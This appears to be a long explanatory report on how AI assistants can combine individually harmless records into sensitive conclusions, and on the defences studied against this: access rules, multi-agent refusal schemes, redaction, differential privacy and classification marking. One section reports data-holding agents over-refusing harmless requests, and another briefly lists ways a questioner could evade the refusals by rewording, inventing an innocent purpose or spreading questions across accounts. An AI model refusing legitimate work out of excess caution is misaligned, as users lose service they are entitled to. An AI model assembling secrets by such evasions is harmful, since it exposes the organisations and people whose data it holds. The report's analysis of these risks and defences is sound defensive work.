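As written, the rule would not prevent the merger conclusion, because all four records belong to one company. To prevent it, the company would have to put the four kinds of record in one conflict class, as if they belonged to competing companies. An assistant that had opened the travel bookings could then open none of the other three, and the probability of a merger would stay at 9%. A looser rule that allowed any two of the four would keep the probability below 40%. But somebody would have to foresee the combination before creating the class. The rule could also produce strange refusals. For example, an employee who looked up a colleague's flight in March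 might be unable to ask about meeting rooms in June.

The company would also have to decide whose reading counts. Brewer and Nash apply the rule to the human user rather than to each program, because a user could otherwise open one competitor's files in one program and another competitor's files in a different program. By the same reasoning, everything an agent and its helper agents read, across all sessions, should count towards the record of the person who gave the agent the task.

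Clearing the agent's context between tasks should not reset that record, because the user may still have the earlier answers. But if an agent has read one client's files without sending or saving anything, the company could erase its context and stored notes and then safely let it work on a competitor's files. This wouldn't work with a human analyst, who would still remember the first client's files.

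Letting users write to files can also leak information. Suppose one analyst can read about Oil Company A and a bank, and another can read about Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies a fact about Oil Company A into the bank's file, the second can read it there. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash don't let users write to one company's file if they can read another company's confidential data. They make an exception for data disguised well enough to hide which company it describes, and they assume that such disguise is possible.

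Kessler (1992) notes in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that the original rule is restrictive, since a user can write to only one file, and only early in the system's life. Kessler's alternative changes the conflict classes as information moves, which allows more writing but also creates new walls. That would suit an AI assistant better, because its main job is to read several files and write something new, which the original rule would usually prohibit.

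Both versions protect only against what users read on the computer. If an employee saw the law firm's partners in the lobby, no table records that evidence.

### Agents that consider why someone is asking

Unlike an access list, a language model can consider what a person is trying to find out. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Vaidehi Patil, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal tested whether this helps. They divided data among several AI agents, each with its own table, and had another agent question them one at a time and combine the answers.

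In one scenario, the questioner has a list of employee numbers for flights to Honolulu. One agent knows how each trip was paid for, another has names and departments, and a third has the approvals. Together their answers identify an employee who flew on a company voucher and the manager who approved it.

The 119 scenarios covered both sensitive and harmless conclusions, so agents that refused every question would have scored badly. The questioner was always Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. The researchers tried three models for the agents that held the data. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of sensitive conclusions the questioner failed to reach, and the second is the share of harmless tasks it completed.

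| Model holding the data | Ordinary reasoning | Reasoning about the questioner's aims | Voting with a shared history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With ordinary reasoning, two of the models showed no sign of distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones. When Qwen3-32B held the data, the questioner reached 68.9% of the sensitive conclusions and completed the same share of the harmless tasks. With Gemini-2.5-pro, both rates were 65.9%. So in some of the sensitive cases counted as blocked, the questioner probably just made a mistake.

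The researchers told the agents which combination was sensitive and showed them the earlier questions. With this information alone, the blocking rate reached only 39.1% for Gemini-2.5-pro and fell slightly for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5's rate rose from 70.5% to 92.1%, without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. More capable models may need less elaborate defences, although one model is weak evidence for that.

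The second method adds a step in which each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and wants to find out. If the questions seem designed to collect all or most of a sensitive combination, the agent refuses. This raised the blocking rate to 89–97%, but the agents also refused legitimate requests. The share of harmless tasks they completed fell by about 12 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, 13 for Gemini-2.5-pro and 2 for GPT-5.

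These rates measure how well the agents recognised a combination that someone had already described to them, not whether they could discover a new one. In the merger example, somebody would have to tell the agents that travel, rooms, legal invoices and trading notices are sensitive when combined.

The researchers gave the questioner a correct plan for what information to get from which agent. A real questioner would have to work out the plan and might fail, so the results approximate an upper bound on leakage, but only with respect to planning. A stronger model might also reword a question after a refusal, invent an innocent purpose or spread its questions over several accounts, so a blocking rate of 97% against Qwen3-32B does not guarantee a similar rate against such a model.

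### The shared history is another aggregation

In the voting defence, the agents pool the questions they have received and the answers they have given. Each agent then votes on whether to answer the next question, and a single vote to refuse blocks the answer. This defence blocked slightly fewer sensitive conclusions than reasoning about aims did, but the questioner completed more of the harmless tasks. In the Honolulu scenario, the voters let the questioner learn how the trips were paid for but withheld the names and approvals.

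The pooled history can itself reveal the secret. Suppose four agents each hold one of the four records in the merger example, and a questioner has obtained the first three. The fourth agent, which holds the trading notice, receives a history containing the other three answers so that it can vote. It then has all four pieces and could write the conclusion itself. Before the company introduced the defence, that agent knew only that executives could not trade. Its refusal stops this questioner, but an intruder who broke into the agent would no longer need to approach the other three.

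The agents could share less. Brewer and Nash's model needs only a record of which files each user has opened, not their contents. Similarly, the pool could record that someone has received an answer about legal invoices but leave out the law firm's name. The votes would then be less accurate, because an agent could not tell a merger specialist's bill from one for a parking dispute. Even a list of topics can be revealing, as the dispute over the FBI's search slips showed.

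The company could also give the full history to one separate checker that nobody else can query. The other agents would get no new information, but the company would have one extremely sensitive system to protect.

It is also unclear how much the pool contributes. Patil and colleagues tested a version in which one agent votes several times without seeing the other agents' answers. They scored each defence by averaging its two rates.

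| Model holding the data | Repeated votes by one agent | Voting with a shared history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 76.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.3% | 77.2% |

Pooling improved two models' results by three or four points and barely changed the third's. For GPT-5, a description of the sensitive combination and a list of earlier questions worked slightly better than either kind of voting, at 78.0%. A company with a capable model might reasonably try that first, since it doesn't require every agent to see the others' answers.

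### Limits on what one task may join

An organisation could limit how many sources a task may combine, which would avoid having to judge anyone's aims. Ashby and colleagues describe a database of 1,000 records in which any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The designer divides it into ten blocks of 100 and lets each user open three. The drawback is that a user who needs a single record from a fourth block can't have it.

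In the merger example, a limit of two records per task would be strict enough for any single task, but the employee could set two tasks that each use two of the records and combine the answers. The limit must therefore cover everything the employee asks over some period, which again requires a history of their requests. Even then, two colleagues could divide the work. The limit would also allow conclusions that need only two sources, which the models in TOP-Bench usually disclosed.

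The number of sources is a poor guide to risk. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) examines a similar rule that limits how many characteristics, such as department or sex, a query may mention. Its example has 165 records and four characteristics, with 4, 5, 8 and 2 possible values. These produce 16 possible tables of counts, from a single overall total to a table that divides people by all four characteristics at once.

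A limit of one characteristic per table allows only five of the 16 tables, while a rule requiring an average of at least ten people per cell allows eight. Combining the characteristics with 8 and 2 values gives 16 cells of about ten people each, whereas combining those with 5 and 8 values gives 40 cells of about four. A limit on the number of characteristics would treat these two tables the same, although smaller cells are more likely to identify somebody.

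Forty maintenance reports on one pump may reveal less than one legal invoice and one trading notice read together. A limit on how many subject areas an assistant can combine in one task would account for this. The assistant could read any number of maintenance reports, but it could not combine legal, travel and trading records.

Unfortunately, much useful work crosses subject areas. An accountant checks an expense claim by comparing card payments with calendars and travel bookings. A fraud investigator follows money from an invoice to a bank account and then to someone's email. An engineer might find out why a machine keeps failing by comparing repair logs with staff rotas and customer complaints. Patil and colleagues give the example of flagging redundant insurance claims. A limit strict enough to hide the merger would prevent much of this work. The company could exempt accountants and investigators,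 but their AI assistants can already read the most, so they are the most likely to reach a sensitive conclusion.

The workshop papers in Burns summarize a debate over a similar rule in some Army systems, which made any set of more than five records secret. Some participants thought the Army really needed to protect what a reader could infer from the records, which a fixed number measures only roughly. Bill Maimone of the database company Oracle suggested letting users continue but raising an alarm if they requested too many records.

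An alarm interferes less with ordinary work than a ban does. But Ashby and colleagues warn that a log review detects a collection only after someone has assembled it, and that a patient adversary can gather records too slowly to attract attention. An AI assistant could instead pause when a task reached a third subject area and ask a manager to approve the next search. The manager would still need to know which combinations are dangerous, and a manager who gets fifty requests a day will probably approve them all.

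## Can reviewers or software predict which facts will combine?

Reviewers and software can predict some dangerous combinations, mainly when they know in advance which secret to protect and what other information a reader will have. They are much less reliable at finding combinations nobody has listed, and a reader may always have information the reviewer has never seen. Mathematical guarantees exist only for certain kinds of statistics.

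### Two redacted copies of one email

In 1987 William Cockell sent a White House email to Colin Powell, then the deputy national security adviser, about a meeting Powell had missed. A reviewer later prepared Powell's copy for release and blacked out parts of the middle. A little over a week later, the same reviewer blacked out the top and bottom of Cockell's copy instead. Both times the reviewer classified the deletions as Secret, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified documents.

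*Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) compares the two copies. One refers to a discussion about restructuring the debt Egypt owed for American arms, but omits the statement that led to it. The other omits the reference to Egypt but includes a question about whether one or both US aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. In 1984, the *Washington Post* reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Rollings and Oard conclude that the officials were discussing how debt relief might help secure permission for such ships.

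Other public documents support this conclusion. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1986) reported that Egypt barred the nuclear-powered carrier *Enterprise* from the canal in 1986 after asking for a special payment of $500,000 for an earlier passage. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Ministerial Private Office files* include a British telegram about the Egyptian president's visit to Washington. The telegram covers both debt relief and the passage of nuclear-powered warships. Britain released it in 2018, and American reviewers had no control over that decision.

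Blanton (2016), the Archive's director, told a congressional committee that the reviewer was highly experienced and held top-level clearances. The reviewer blamed the difference on the news, saying that something in the *Washington Post* must have made Egypt and military aid seem sensitive the first time. By the second time, the reviewer had forgotten the document, and the news was about the Iran-Contra arms deals.

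Software could have prevented this mistake by finding the earlier release and showing it to the reviewer, which Rollings and Oard consider straightforward. Agencies have often failed to do even that. In 1997 the State Department released the full record of a 1973 conversation between Henry Kissinger and Mao Zedong. In *Dubious Secrets*, Richelson, Burr and Blanton (2003) report that another archive released the same conversation with deletions in 2002 because its reviewer did not know about the first release.

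The problem is much harder when the pieces are in different documents. A reviewer would have to search everything public for anything that could complete the inference. They would also have to allow for the better models that Klein expects rivals to have later. A reviewer who can't tell which pieces matter may remove far too many. The US military's European Command deleted more than 100 items marked unclassified from a 1999 directive on reconnaissance, including document titles and explanations of terms such as "imagery". Richelson and colleagues give this as an example of mosaic reasoning taken to extremes.

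People find such inferences hard to predict even from one short text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 US adults which of eight personal traits, such as age or income, a language model could infer from short synthetic comments. Participants did only slightly better than chance. They were then told the trait and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, but their rewrites worked in only 28% of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common method and the least effective. Making the text vaguer worked better. Trained reviewers might do better, but they would also have to consider many more documents.

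### Removing one sentence at a time

Rollings and Oard tested whether software could do the reviewer's job. They used HotpotQA, a collection of questions whose answers depend on facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph, and treated the answers to 4,000 questions as secrets. In their example, the secret is that Jack Lemmon won a best actor award. A reader can infer this from the facts that Lemmon played the lead in *The Apartment* and that the film won an award for its lead actor.

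Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which were enough to answer it. One of those two represented a document under review, which the software could redact. The other nine paragraphs represented information that was already public, which the software could not change. An AI system first tried to answer the question from all ten paragraphs. The researchers then removed each sentence of the reviewed paragraph in turn and checked whether the system still got the answer.

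| System | Secrets recovered from the full text | One redaction could prevent this | No single redaction could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| Older neural network | 1,697 | 261 | 1,436 |

Beam Retriever, a system built for this kind of question, recovered the most secrets. For 2,083 of them, about three-quarters, no single redaction in the reviewed paragraph protected the secret. Rollings and Oard give three possible reasons: the system had learned the answer in training, another sentence in the same paragraph gave the same clue, or the public paragraphs alone were enough. Removing two sentences might protect the secret in the second case, but no redaction would in the other two. The researchers did not test multiple redactions because the number of combinations grows too quickly.

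In a second experiment, Rollings and Oard hid 150 facts from a network of 4,245 simple facts about films, people and places, and used three other systems to infer them. All three systems could infer 21 of the hidden facts from the public part of the network alone, and none could infer another 46 even with the material under review. For 35 more, no single removal was enough to protect them. Removing one fact could help protect only the remaining 48, about a third, from at least one system.

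Trying every redaction is practical for a paragraph of about four sentences but not for a large archive, so the researchers also asked GPT-4o and Llama to name one sentence that helped explain their answer, and treated that sentence as a suggested redaction. Each model picked a useful sentence in 54% of the cases where one existed. Rollings and Oard call this no better than random, although a random choice would do that well only if about half the sentences in those paragraphs were useful. Beam Retriever picked a useful sentence in 94% of its cases.

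However, the 94% measures only how well redactions chosen for Beam Retriever worked against Beam Retriever itself. Against GPT-4o, those redactions stopped only 29% of the inferences that a single redaction could have prevented, while simply deleting a sentence that contained the answer stopped 35%. Redactions chosen for GPT-4o stopped 45% of Beam Retriever's preventable inferences. The system that was best at drawing conclusions was therefore a poor guide to which redactions would stop other systems. An organisation doesn't know which model an adversary will use, so it should test its redactions against several.

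### Do newer models redact better?

The models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, on 514 texts from student essays, emails at the energy company Enron and emails from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State. For each text, the researchers listed the statements a reader could infer and marked those that a security policy protected. A model rewrote the text to comply with the policy, and another model judged which statements a reader could still infer.

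The highest-scoring run, by GPT-5-mini, removed 80.9% of the sensitive statements but preserved only 37.6% of the harmless ones. Masking individual words and phrases preserved between 73% and 85% of the harmless statements but removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive ones. The models that rewrote whole passages were better at hiding implications, but they also removed much of the text's useful content. A fairly small model judged these results, and a stronger reader might infer more.

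One small model removed 64.1% of sensitive statements when it redacted whole texts, but only 55.2% when it received each text in instalments, because it had to redact the earlier parts without the later ones. An agency that releases related documents over several years has the same problem.

In both studies, as in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, the researchers had already specified what was secret. A company planning a merger can likewise specify that the merger is secret, but it can't specify a conclusion that nobody has thought of yet, such as that a pattern in sick leave reveals a dangerous chemical in one workshop.

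### A guarantee for statistics

Differential privacy avoids the need to predict combinations. It is a property of software that adds random noise to its answers, so that each answer would be almost as likely if one person's data were different. The number epsilon (ε) defines "almost". For any two databases that differ only in one person's record, and for any possible answer:

probability of the answer from one database ≤ *e*^ε × probability of the answer from the other

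The likelihood ratio of an answer therefore can't exceed *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the same limit by saying that including a person's data changes the odds of a correct guess about them by at most that factor.

Suppose a researcher asks whether a particular employee belongs to a union. The software gives the true answer 62.2% of the time and the false one 37.8% of the time. A "yes" is about 1.65 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, which corresponds to an epsilon of 0.5.

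The software adds noise to totals. To hide any salary of up to $200,000 at an epsilon of 0.5, a standard method adds or subtracts about $400,000 on average. That would hide the new recruit's $90,000 salary, which two exact totals revealed, but it would also make a small team's payroll total useless. The same noise would change the average salary of 10,000 employees by only about $40.

The guarantee provides two assurances that redaction does not. It holds whatever the reader already knows, as *Differential Privacy* (2014) explains. Later analysis of an answer also cannot increase the loss of privacy, so a better model next year cannot extract more from it than the limit allows.

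Further answers do increase the loss, and the simplest rule is to add the epsilons. Ten answers at 0.5 each have a total epsilon of 5, so together they can shift the odds by a factor of up to *e*^5, or about 148. If a reader starts with a probability *p*, *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) derives a limit on where they can end up, which in this case simplifies to:

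highest possible probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^−ε × (1 − *p*) / *p*)

If a reader starts out thinking a fact is 2% likely to be true, one answer with a privacy parameter (epsilon) of 0.5 can raise that probability to at most 3.3%, but ten such answers can raise it to as much as 75%.

The limit describes the worst case. If the researcher got ten independent answers about the union member, the odds would shift toward the truth by the full factor of 148 only if all ten were true, and the chance of that is less than 1%. But small privacy losses can add up quickly over a long series. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) gives an example of daily releases under a related definition. The limit on the change in an adversary's probability was 38 percentage points after a week, 67 after a month and more than 98 after 202 days.

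The four merger records have a combined likelihood ratio of 360, which corresponds to a loss of about 5.9 (the natural logarithm of 360), so they reveal more than the ten noisy answers ever could. If the company set a limit of 1, a reader who started at 2% could never get above about 5.3%, but the company would have to withhold all four records, because even the weakest, the trading freeze, has a loss of 1.1. The comparison may also understate how much the records reveal, because 360 is an estimate for one reader and someone who knew more might learn more from them, whereas the limit of 148 for the noisy answers applies to everyone.

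### Rebuilding a census from its tables

If no noise is added to published statistics, anyone can treat them as equations and solve them. Suppose a census reports that a block has three residents with an average age of 44 and a median age of 30, and that the two women among them have an average age of 24. The women must be 18 and 30, and the man must be 84. Recovering individual records from published statistics is called database reconstruction. The donor example, in which 12 totals revealed nine donations, was a small case of it.

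The US Census Bureau tried this on tables from its own 2010 census and recovered many individual records. It adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census but left state populations exact because they determine each state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The noise makes little difference to figures for a large city but can distort those for a village or a single block. Some demographers and local officials objected to the loss of accuracy.

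### Why the guarantee does not cover a written summary

A statistic can be useful without revealing much about any one person, but a summary of a particular fact has to reveal that fact. The sentence "the company is planning a merger" is informative only if the assistant is much more likely to write it when a merger is planned than when none is. At an epsilon of 0.5, an assistant that wrote the sentence in 60% of the cases where it was true would have to write it in at least 36% of the cases where it was false.

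It is also unclear what would count as one record. A census can protect each person's entry, but a merger leaves traces in flights, room bookings, invoices and notices. Protecting each document separately would let the privacy losses add up. In other cases, the total itself is the secret, as with the Atomic Energy Commission's shipments. Differential privacy would let the Commission publish a fairly accurate total, provided no single shipment affected it much.

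Adding noise to prose can also make it inaccurate and harder to read. A user may accept an average salary that is wrong by $40, but not an assistant that gives the wrong answer about an unpaid invoice 38% of the time. Jeon and colleagues note that formal guarantees often make free text much less fluent and coherent. Rollings and Oard set differential privacy aside because they wanted to remove information from documents without adding anything untrue.

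Making a statement vaguer can hide a detail without introducing a falsehood. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) planted facts in the public records of invented companies, then replaced the revealing statements with true but less specific ones. Four language models could no longer recover any fact that depended on a single statement, and the method required 40% less editing than deletion. The result does not extend to facts that a reader could piece together from several places, and it does not guarantee that other models would also fail.

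### How to test an assistant's conclusions

An organisation can use prediction to find combinations that need protection, but it can't use it to certify that a collection is safe. A company with 10,000 records has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion sets of three, so neither people nor software can check them all. Quist's advice to protect the key item works for the combinations that someone finds. Testers of the assistant can concentrate on the records it actually retrieves and the conclusions it writes.

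The company could start with a copy of its search index and plant four records that point to an invented merger. Because the merger is fictional, the model can't have learned about it in training. Reviewers would first use the same standard to confirm that the four records together support the conclusion and that no single record does, as Qiao and colleagues did for TOP-Bench. The clues should be as indirect as those in ordinary records, since Al Ameen warns that plainly stated facts give an upper limit on real leakage, not an estimate of it.

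Testers would then give the assistant an ordinary employee's permissions and ordinary requests, such as the question about meeting rooms. They should let it search for itself, because it is less likely to reach the conclusion if it never finds the invoice. They should also include some direct questions about mergers and repeat each request several times, since its answers can vary.

The company needs to run the same requests without the planted records to measure lucky guesses. Al Ameen put 128 questions about 16 invented companies to six systems, four of them language models. No system ever answered 56 of the questions correctly, and always choosing the commonest answer would have earned most of each system's score. Al Ameen therefore separates the score into three parts:

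score = share of answers the records support × accuracy on those answers + lucky guesses as a share of all questions

Suppose the records support the answers to 20 of 100 questions. An assistant gets 15 of those right and guesses another 12 correctly. Its score is 27%, but restricting the records would prevent at most the 15 correct answers that came from them.

If the assistant writes the planted conclusion, testers can remove the records one at a time, then in pairs, to see which ones the conclusion depends on. They should repeat this with other models, since a redaction that stops one model from reaching the conclusion may not stop another. They should also repeat it whenever the company replaces the model or connects a new data source.

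To find conclusions that nobody has listed, testers could give a model groups of records that the assistant has retrieved together and ask for the most sensitive conclusion each group supports. A person who knows the business could then judge the results. Testers can roughly check this search with the planted conclusions. If it finds 18 out of 20, it probably misses at least a tenth of the real ones, which may be subtler.

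Finding no leaks in testing would still leave considerable doubt about how often an assistant leaks. If testers make 300 representative requests and see no leak, they can be 95% confident only that the leakage rate is below about 1%. An assistant that handles 50,000 requests a day could still leak almost 500 times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 representative requests without a leak.

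## How should an AI's output be marked and released?

Testing cannot rule out leaks, so an organisation also needs a way to label each output and decide who may receive it. The simplest rule is label inheritance, also called the high-water mark, under which an output takes the most restrictive label among its sources. Software can apply this rule to anything an assistant writes because it only has to compare labels, not interpret the text. Because the rule ignores the text's content, the label it assigns can be too low or too high.

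### When the inherited label is wrong

In the merger example, all four records are open to all staff, so the assistant's answer is too. But each label reflects only what its own record reveals, and the answer combines all four. Comparing the labels can't produce one stricter than the strictest of the four.

The opposite error occurs when the assistant reads a restricted source but uses nothing from it. Suppose one of the 12 people who can open the board memo asks which large rooms are free on Thursday and wants to forward the answer to the receptionist. The memo mentions a meeting room, so the search finds it and the assistant reads it along with the reservations. The answer contains nothing from the memo but inherits its label, so the receptionist can't open it.

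| Answer | Sources read | Inherited label | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The company is planning a merger" | Four open records | All staff | The memo's 12 readers |
| "Rooms 3 and 5 are free on Thursday" | Room reservations and board memo | The memo's 12 readers | All staff |

Over-marking spreads when an assistant's answers become sources for new ones. Suppose 1% of a company's documents are restricted, spread evenly, and the assistant reads 20 documents for each answer. About 18% of answers will inherit a restricted label (1 − 0.99^20). If the company saves those answers and the assistant later uses 20 of them to write each new one, about 98% of the new answers will be restricted.

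The company can reduce this by counting only the sources that contributed to an answer. The software can test whether the memo contributed by running the request again without it. Searching the answer for copied phrases would miss cases where the memo changed the answer without being quoted. Suppose the memo says that the board will need Room 5 on Thursday, but nobody has booked it yet. The assistant leaves Room 5 off its list of free rooms, and the receptionist, who can see that it is unbooked, learns that somebody has plans for it. A second run without the memo would put Room 5 back on the list. Because a model's answers vary, the software would have to run both versions a few times, so this check makes most sense for answers that somebody wants to share more widely.

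The label inherited from the contributing sources should then be a minimum. The company also asks what label the text would need if an employee had written it without any sources, and uses the stricter of the two. The merger sentence inherits an "all staff" label, but its content should be restricted to the 12 readers, so the company uses that restriction. Only someone responsible for the restricted source should be able to approve a label below the minimum. For example, an average salary draws on every payslip, but a finance director could reasonably approve it for general release.

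### What the US marking rules require

US rules for classified documents avoid some over-marking because they base markings on what a document contains, not on what its author read. Under *Subpart C—Identification and Markings* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), staff mark each portion of a document, usually a paragraph, and mark the whole document at the highest level of any portion. An analyst who consults a Secret report but uses nothing from it does not have to mark their own document Secret.

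The rule for database output is cruder. If the software can't determine the correct marking for the results of a query, the results are marked at the highest level of anything in the database, with a warning not to use them as a source for derivative classification. An AI assistant that searches a large index has much the same problem. This default would mark a summary of the canteen's opening hours Top Secret on a Top Secret network, and would mark the air base summary unclassified on an unclassified network, even though it reveals that a squadron is about to deploy.

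In a compilation, each paragraph can carry a "(U)" for unclassified while the document as a whole is marked Secret, with instructions explaining when the paragraphs together are classified and when they are not. This format suits a file that holds the air base's four records side by side, but not a summary that states the deployment outright, because the sentence stating it is a portion and is Secret on its own.

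The executive order directs staff to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum where practicable, so that the rest can circulate. An AI system could do this automatically, but moving the sentence that states the deployment may not be enough. If the remaining text still lists the fuel, the cancelled leave, the interpreters and the vaccines, a reader can work out the deployment from them, so the writer would have to remove some of those facts too.

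Inheritance can also make a label last too long. A document with several classified sources stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of them, which may be 25 years or more. Many derived conclusions lose their sensitivity much sooner. The deployment may stop being secret when the squadron arrives, and the merger when the company announces it. An official making an original classification decision can have classification end with an event, such as the completion of an operation. A company could do the same with its own labels.

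### Who can classify what a model wrote?

The Obama administration's order covers derivative classification in section 2.1. It defines the term to include "generating in new form" information that is already classified, which describes an AI summary of classified sources well. If an analyst asks a model to summarise one Secret report and two Confidential ones, the software can propose the Secret marking and list the three sources, as the order requires.

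A person still has to apply the marking. The order requires that person to be identifiable by name and position or by a personal identifier, and to take training that emphasizes avoiding over-classification at least once every two years. These requirements make little sense for software, so the analyst should check the proposed marking and take responsibility for it.

A secret that first appears in the summary has no source marking to carry forward. But if a classification guide lists a deploying squadron's destination as Secret, the user can mark the air base summary Secret. eCFR's *Subpart B—Classification* treats this as a derivative decision because an official has already made the original one. If no guide covers the conclusion, the user must refer it to an original classification authority.

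That authority has to be an individual, so it can't be a model. The Pentagon plans to make an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), the authoritative reference for original decisions. Under the order, ACME could store officials' decisions, but it couldn't make those decisions itself unless the President changed the rules.

Referral follows the 30-day procedure in section 1.3(e), which puts the duty on the employee, contractor, licensee, certificate holder or grantee who originates information and believes that it requires classification. A language model is none of these. The company that supplied the model may be a contractor, but its staff will often never see the text.

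The person who requested the summary is the best candidate to protect it, because they caused the text to exist and are usually the first to read it. However, the duty depends on whether that person believes the text is sensitive, and a clerk who asked about fuel deliveries may not notice that the answer reveals a deployment. If an agent works overnight and saves its summaries to a shared folder, nobody may read them until morning, when several people could open the file at once. An agency could close this gap by naming a person responsible for each automated task and requiring staff to protect any text that the software flags. The named person should know enough about the subject to judge the flag.

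Even someone who recognises the problem may find it hard to protect the text. They may have no security clearance, and the computer that produced the summary may be approved only for unclassified work. They would need a secure way to pass the text on, and technicians might have to remove copies from the original system.

### Referrals at machine volume

Section 1.3(e) is headed "Exceptional cases". Suppose an agency's assistants write 50,000 summaries a day and staff refer one in 1,000, or 50 a day. If each referral takes two hours to decide, the agency needs about 13 full-time officials to handle them. If each waits the full 30 days, 1,500 summaries are pending at any time. The whole Defense Department has only hundreds of officials with original authority, according to an Air Force notice described by DefenseScoop, and they have other duties.

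The solution is for an official to rule on each kind of conclusion once. The order requires agencies to add original decisions to their classification guides in good time. After an official has ruled on one summary that reveals a deployment, staff can use the guide to mark the next thousand like it. If 48 of the 50 daily referrals repeat a known pattern, officials have to decide only two, which takes four hours. This works only if the guide's entry describes the conclusion and not the records behind it, because next month's summary may reach the same conclusion from records of maps and tents instead of vaccines.

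The order does not specify what happens if an agency misses the 30-day deadline. But because significant doubt rules out classification, a software flag justifies protecting a summary only briefly, and an official who can't describe any damage should release it.

### Federal guidance covers what goes in

ISOO, the office that supervises classification, addressed AI in Notice 2026-01, dated March 30, 2026. In it, ISOO bars staff from entering classified information or CUI into unapproved systems. It also advises agencies to involve their technology, security, classification and CUI staff when they decide what a system may hold, and tells them to update their policies. The notice contains no rule on compilation or on how to mark a system's output.

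The notice also sorts AI systems by how information moves through them. An "open" system takes in new information and may change as a result, while a "closed" one works within fixed boundaries. A one-way system can draw on outside sources, such as the public web, without passing on what its users enter. The notice describes one-way systems as common in regulated settings because they protect users' data.

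That is sensible if the worry is secrets escaping through the prompt. But for derived conclusions, a one-way system may be riskier than a closed one, because it can combine an agency's unreleased records with anything on the web. If the missing piece comes from the web, reviewers can't tell from the agency's own records that the answer is sensitive.

A system can also come to hold information above its approved level without anyone breaking the input rule. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Navy ordered its staff to move to GenAI.mil, a platform approved for CUI. Staff are allowed to enter the air base's four records there. If the model then writes that a squadron is about to deploy, the platform contains a conclusion that may be Secret.

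Later federal guidance has not filled the gap. A September 2 notice from ISOO (2026) requires agencies to mark CUI consistently in every format, including emails and metadata. It refers to the March notice but adds nothing about AI outputs. Its closest provision requires agencies to give a main contractor a process for identifying CUI that the contractor develops itself, which could include something the contractor's AI has worked out. ISOO's list of notices, which runs to November 2026, has no other title about AI, and the only one about compilation dates from 2017. The National Archives issued AI guidance in August, but it concerns which records agencies must keep, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

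### The Pentagon's promised guide

The Defense Department recognised the problem early. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima, a group within its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to study generative AI. At a conference in February 2024, an audience member asked the task force's commander, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, about models that combine unclassified data and reveal something classified. Lugo said people had already asked him the same question about five times that day, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*.

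Lugo would not officially call sensitive AI summaries of unclassified material a problem yet, but thought the problem very likely, since people could already combine unclassified facts this way without AI. Models made it worse because they were fast and had access to so much material. Lugo's example was a series of small operational details that together show where a unit will be and when. Maintenance manuals were another possible source of sensitive combinations. Lugo also doubted that anyone could trust an apparent secret in a model's output to be real, so an official marking that output might spend time classifying a fabrication.

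The task force was writing a classification guide for language models, and Lugo said it could not declare its mission complete without one. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published that December, does not mention the guide. It recommends closing the task force and continuing research on security concerns "such as classification by aggregation". The department may have finished a guide without releasing it, since it does not publish even unclassified guides. But the public summary treats aggregation as an open research problem.

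### What automated marking tools can do

Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) reports that the Pentagon sought a tool that would suggest a document's classification level, decide who could have access and redact the document to suit each reader. Six years later, David Broyles of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, said that language models had made little difference and that the task was still very hard. He pointed out in Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification* that classification guides usually specify what to protect but not why. A person can often supply the reason and apply it to a new case, but software that has only the guide may not be able to.

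ARLIS (2024), a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, presented several tools for reviewers who decide whether old documents can be declassified. One labels names, places and quantities. Another finds words that appear near each other, including related forms, so a search for "dying" also finds "died". Reviewers can build a filter for each rule, such as one that highlights any mention of a war together with a date. The software shows why it highlighted a passage.

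The presentation also covers a State Department model that gives each document a score between 0 and 1. A document scoring above 0.9 should probably stay classified, one scoring below 0.1 can probably be declassified, and the rest go to further review. If the scores were accurate probabilities, about one in ten documents just below the lower threshold would still need protection. Lowering that threshold would catch more of them but send more documents to human reviewers. ARLIS expects that software can apply some rules alone, such as lists of forbidden words, but that others will always need a human reviewer.

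In a 2025 study at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton trained models to predict the original classification level of declassified government documents. The model that was best at finding Top Secret documents missed almost 30% of them. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that the dataset was small and that the human markings they used as correct answers were themselves uncertain. The models were also fairly small, and current ones may do better.

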